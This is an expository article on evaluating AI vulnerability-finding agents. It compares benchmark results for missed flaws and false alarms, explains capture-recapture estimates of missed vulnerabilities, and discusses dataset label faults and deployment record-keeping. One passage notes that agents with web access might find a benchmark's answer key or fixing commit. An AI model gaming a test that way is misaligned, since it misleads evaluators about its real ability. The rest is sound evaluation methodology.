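VLoc Bench does the most to test for both missed vulnerabilities and false alarms. In *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) give an agent a whole project and a type of weakness to look for, such as path traversal. The agent has 15 commands for reading the code and must name the files that contain the flaw. It then repeats the task on the patched project, where the right answer is to name no files. The 500 flaws come from 290 projects.

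| System | File F1 on vulnerable projects | Patched projects cleared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 0.229 | 28% |
| Antares-3B, a specialised model | 0.223 | 3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.186 | 58% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.024 | 87% |
| CodeQL | 0.023 | 99% |

GPT-5.5 and Antares-3B are nearly equal in the first column, but GPT-5.5 wrongly reports files in 72% of the patched projects and Antares-3B in 97%. GLM-5.2 finds somewhat less but raises a false alarm in only 42%, so it may be the best choice for a team with little time. A tester who looked only at the second column would pick a system like Granite-4.0-1B, a small model that cleared every patched project but never named a correct file in a vulnerable one.

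The real false alarm rates may be lower than these. A patched project may still contain another flaw of the same type, and Priyanshu and colleagues would count a report of it as false. The real rates may also be higher, because an agent that runs out of commands before answering gets credit for clearing the project. For 38% of the vulnerable projects, none of the tested systems named a single correct file, although they had only 15 commands, far fewer than a real audit would allow.

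*VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a published description of a flaw. The agent has to find where an attacker's input enters and where it does damage, each to within five lines. The best agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash working through OpenHands, found both locations in seven of the 31 hardest cases. This task is scored only on recall, so listing many wrong locations doesn't lower an agent's score. Two of the benchmark's narrower tasks, which give the agent one of the two locations, do measure precision.

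OpenAI reports the CyberGym result in the table for GPT-5.5-Cyber. It is much higher than the VulnGym result partly because CyberGym's agents can run the program, see immediately whether an input works, and try again, while VulnGym's agents could only read the code.

Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) tests whether agents can find and patch security bugs, and ranks them by a single accuracy figure. On 5 November 2026, a model called Wonder led with 80.4% at $3.66 per test, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 78.0% at $1.34. A buyer can weigh the lower price against the 2.4-point drop in accuracy, but can't tell from the ranking whether that drop would mean more missed bugs or more false alarms.

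After AIxCC, DARPA paid the finalists to use their systems on important open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects by March 2026. This is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, but the count also leaves out missed vulnerabilities and false alarms.

### How to estimate what an auditor missed

**Planting known flaws** in a program lets a team estimate how many real ones an auditor misses. Suppose the team plants 30 flaws, and the auditor finds 24 of them (80%) along with 40 real flaws that nobody knew about. If it finds real flaws as easily as planted ones, those 40 are also 80% of the real total, so the program had about 50 real flaws and the auditor missed about ten. With only 30 planted flaws, the real total could plausibly be from 43 to 65. People also tend to plant flaws that are easier to find than real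 ones, which makes the estimate of misses too low.

Flaws disclosed after a model's training ended are more realistic, and the model can't have memorised them. Ji and colleagues used advisories published between November 2025 and April 2026 for this reason. Such a test goes out of date as soon as the next model trains on newer data, and it contains only flaws that somebody has found. A team can avoid the problem of newer training data by saving the auditor's findings on a particular version and waiting to see what others discover in it. Curl's records made this possible for the Mythos scan in May, whose recall turned out to be at most about 5%.

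The third method uses the **overlap** between two auditors, and doesn't need a known total. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose one auditor finds 30 real flaws, another finds 24 in the same code, and 12 are on both lists. The second auditor found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, its 24 finds imply a total of 60:

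total = (30 × 24) / 12 = 60.

Together the auditors found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different flaws, so about 18 remain.

This works only if one auditor finding a flaw makes the other no more likely to find it. Similar models don't meet this condition, because they learned from much the same code and the same flaws are easy for them to find. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each of two models has a 90% chance of finding any of the 30 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding any of the 70 hard ones. On average, each model finds 34 flaws, 25 of which the other also finds, so together they find 43. The formula estimates a total of 46, which implies that three flaws remain, but the actual number is 57.

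The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum when the auditors are alike. Pairing a fuzzer with a language model, or a model with a human expert, should give a better estimate, but both must search the same code for the same kinds of flaw. If they divide the work between them, they will find few of the same flaws and the estimate will be too high.

False alarms also make the estimate too high, since two auditors rarely invent the same flaw. If each list in the first example had ten more findings, all false, the formula would give (40 × 34) / 12, or 113 flaws. Someone has to check the findings and match the duplicates before applying the formula.

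In CyberGym, two OpenAI models searched 431 open-source projects without any hints. GPT-4.1 found seven previously unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22, including four that GPT-4.1 also found. The formula gives a total of about 39. The models found 25 between them, so at least 14 more were probably there. This estimate is very rough because there were so few shared finds. One more shared find would lower the total to 31, and one fewer would raise it to 51. The estimate also covers only flaws that cause a crash, the only kind the test could detect.

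### Faults in the test sets

Wrong labels limit the accuracy of any score. Ding and colleagues collected estimates of how many functions labeled vulnerable in popular datasets really are vulnerable. The estimates were 25% for BigVul, 52% for CVEFixes and 60% for DiverseVul, compared with 86% to 92% for PrimeVul. A perfect detector would therefore appear to miss nearly half the functions labeled vulnerable in CVEFixes.

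A detector can also score well because its test set repeats functions from its training set. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set, and 18.9% of those in CVEFixes, were exact copies of functions in the training set. One model they trained on BigVul scored an F1 of 0.68 on BigVul's own test and 0.03 on PrimeVul. PrimeVul's cleaner labels and rarer flaws also explain part of that drop.

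Agents can also look up answers. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) lists internet access, the agent's permissions and time limits among the choices that can distort a result. Xiong and Zhang turned off web browsing where they could, because an agent might otherwise find the benchmark's answer key or the commit that fixed the flaw. AIxCC's organisers mostly wrote new flaws for the same reason.

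In many test sets, about half the cases are vulnerable, which makes precision look far better than it would be on real code. At a 15% false positive rate, a detector with 90% recall has a precision of 86% on a balanced test but only about 1% on a program with 20 flaws in 10,000 functions. Testers should report recall and the false positive rate separately, and users should work out the precision for their own code. Adding a lot of ordinary code to the test would be better still, because repaired functions are unusually hard to recognize as safe.

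### What to record once the agent is in use

A deployed auditor produces better evidence than any benchmark if someone records its findings. Each record should include the code version, the auditor's settings, and the severity and probability the auditor assigned. The records should also include findings that a filter or a person dismisses before anyone reports them.

Maintainers should give a more specific verdict than "true" or "false". A plain bug, a duplicate and an invented flaw need different remedies, and a team that records them separately can recalculate its precision under any definition. The team can also use the verdicts to check whether the auditor is overconfident, and correct the auditor's probabilities before relying on them to decide what to report.

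The costs in the threshold formula come from the time spent checking findings. The team should record this time separately for real and false findings, and use the average rather than the median, because a few false reports that take days can account for most of the checking time. It should also record how long each report waited to be read, since a long wait means the queue is full and the threshold should rise.

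What later happens to dismissed findings is the hardest thing to track and the most useful for measuring misses. Whenever someone discovers a flaw in code the auditor has already examined, the team should search the old entries for it. Suppose ten such flaws turn up in a year. The auditor never noticed four of them, its filter dismissed five, and a maintainer rejected one. A better search could have caught at most four, while a more cautious filter could have kept five that the auditor had already found.
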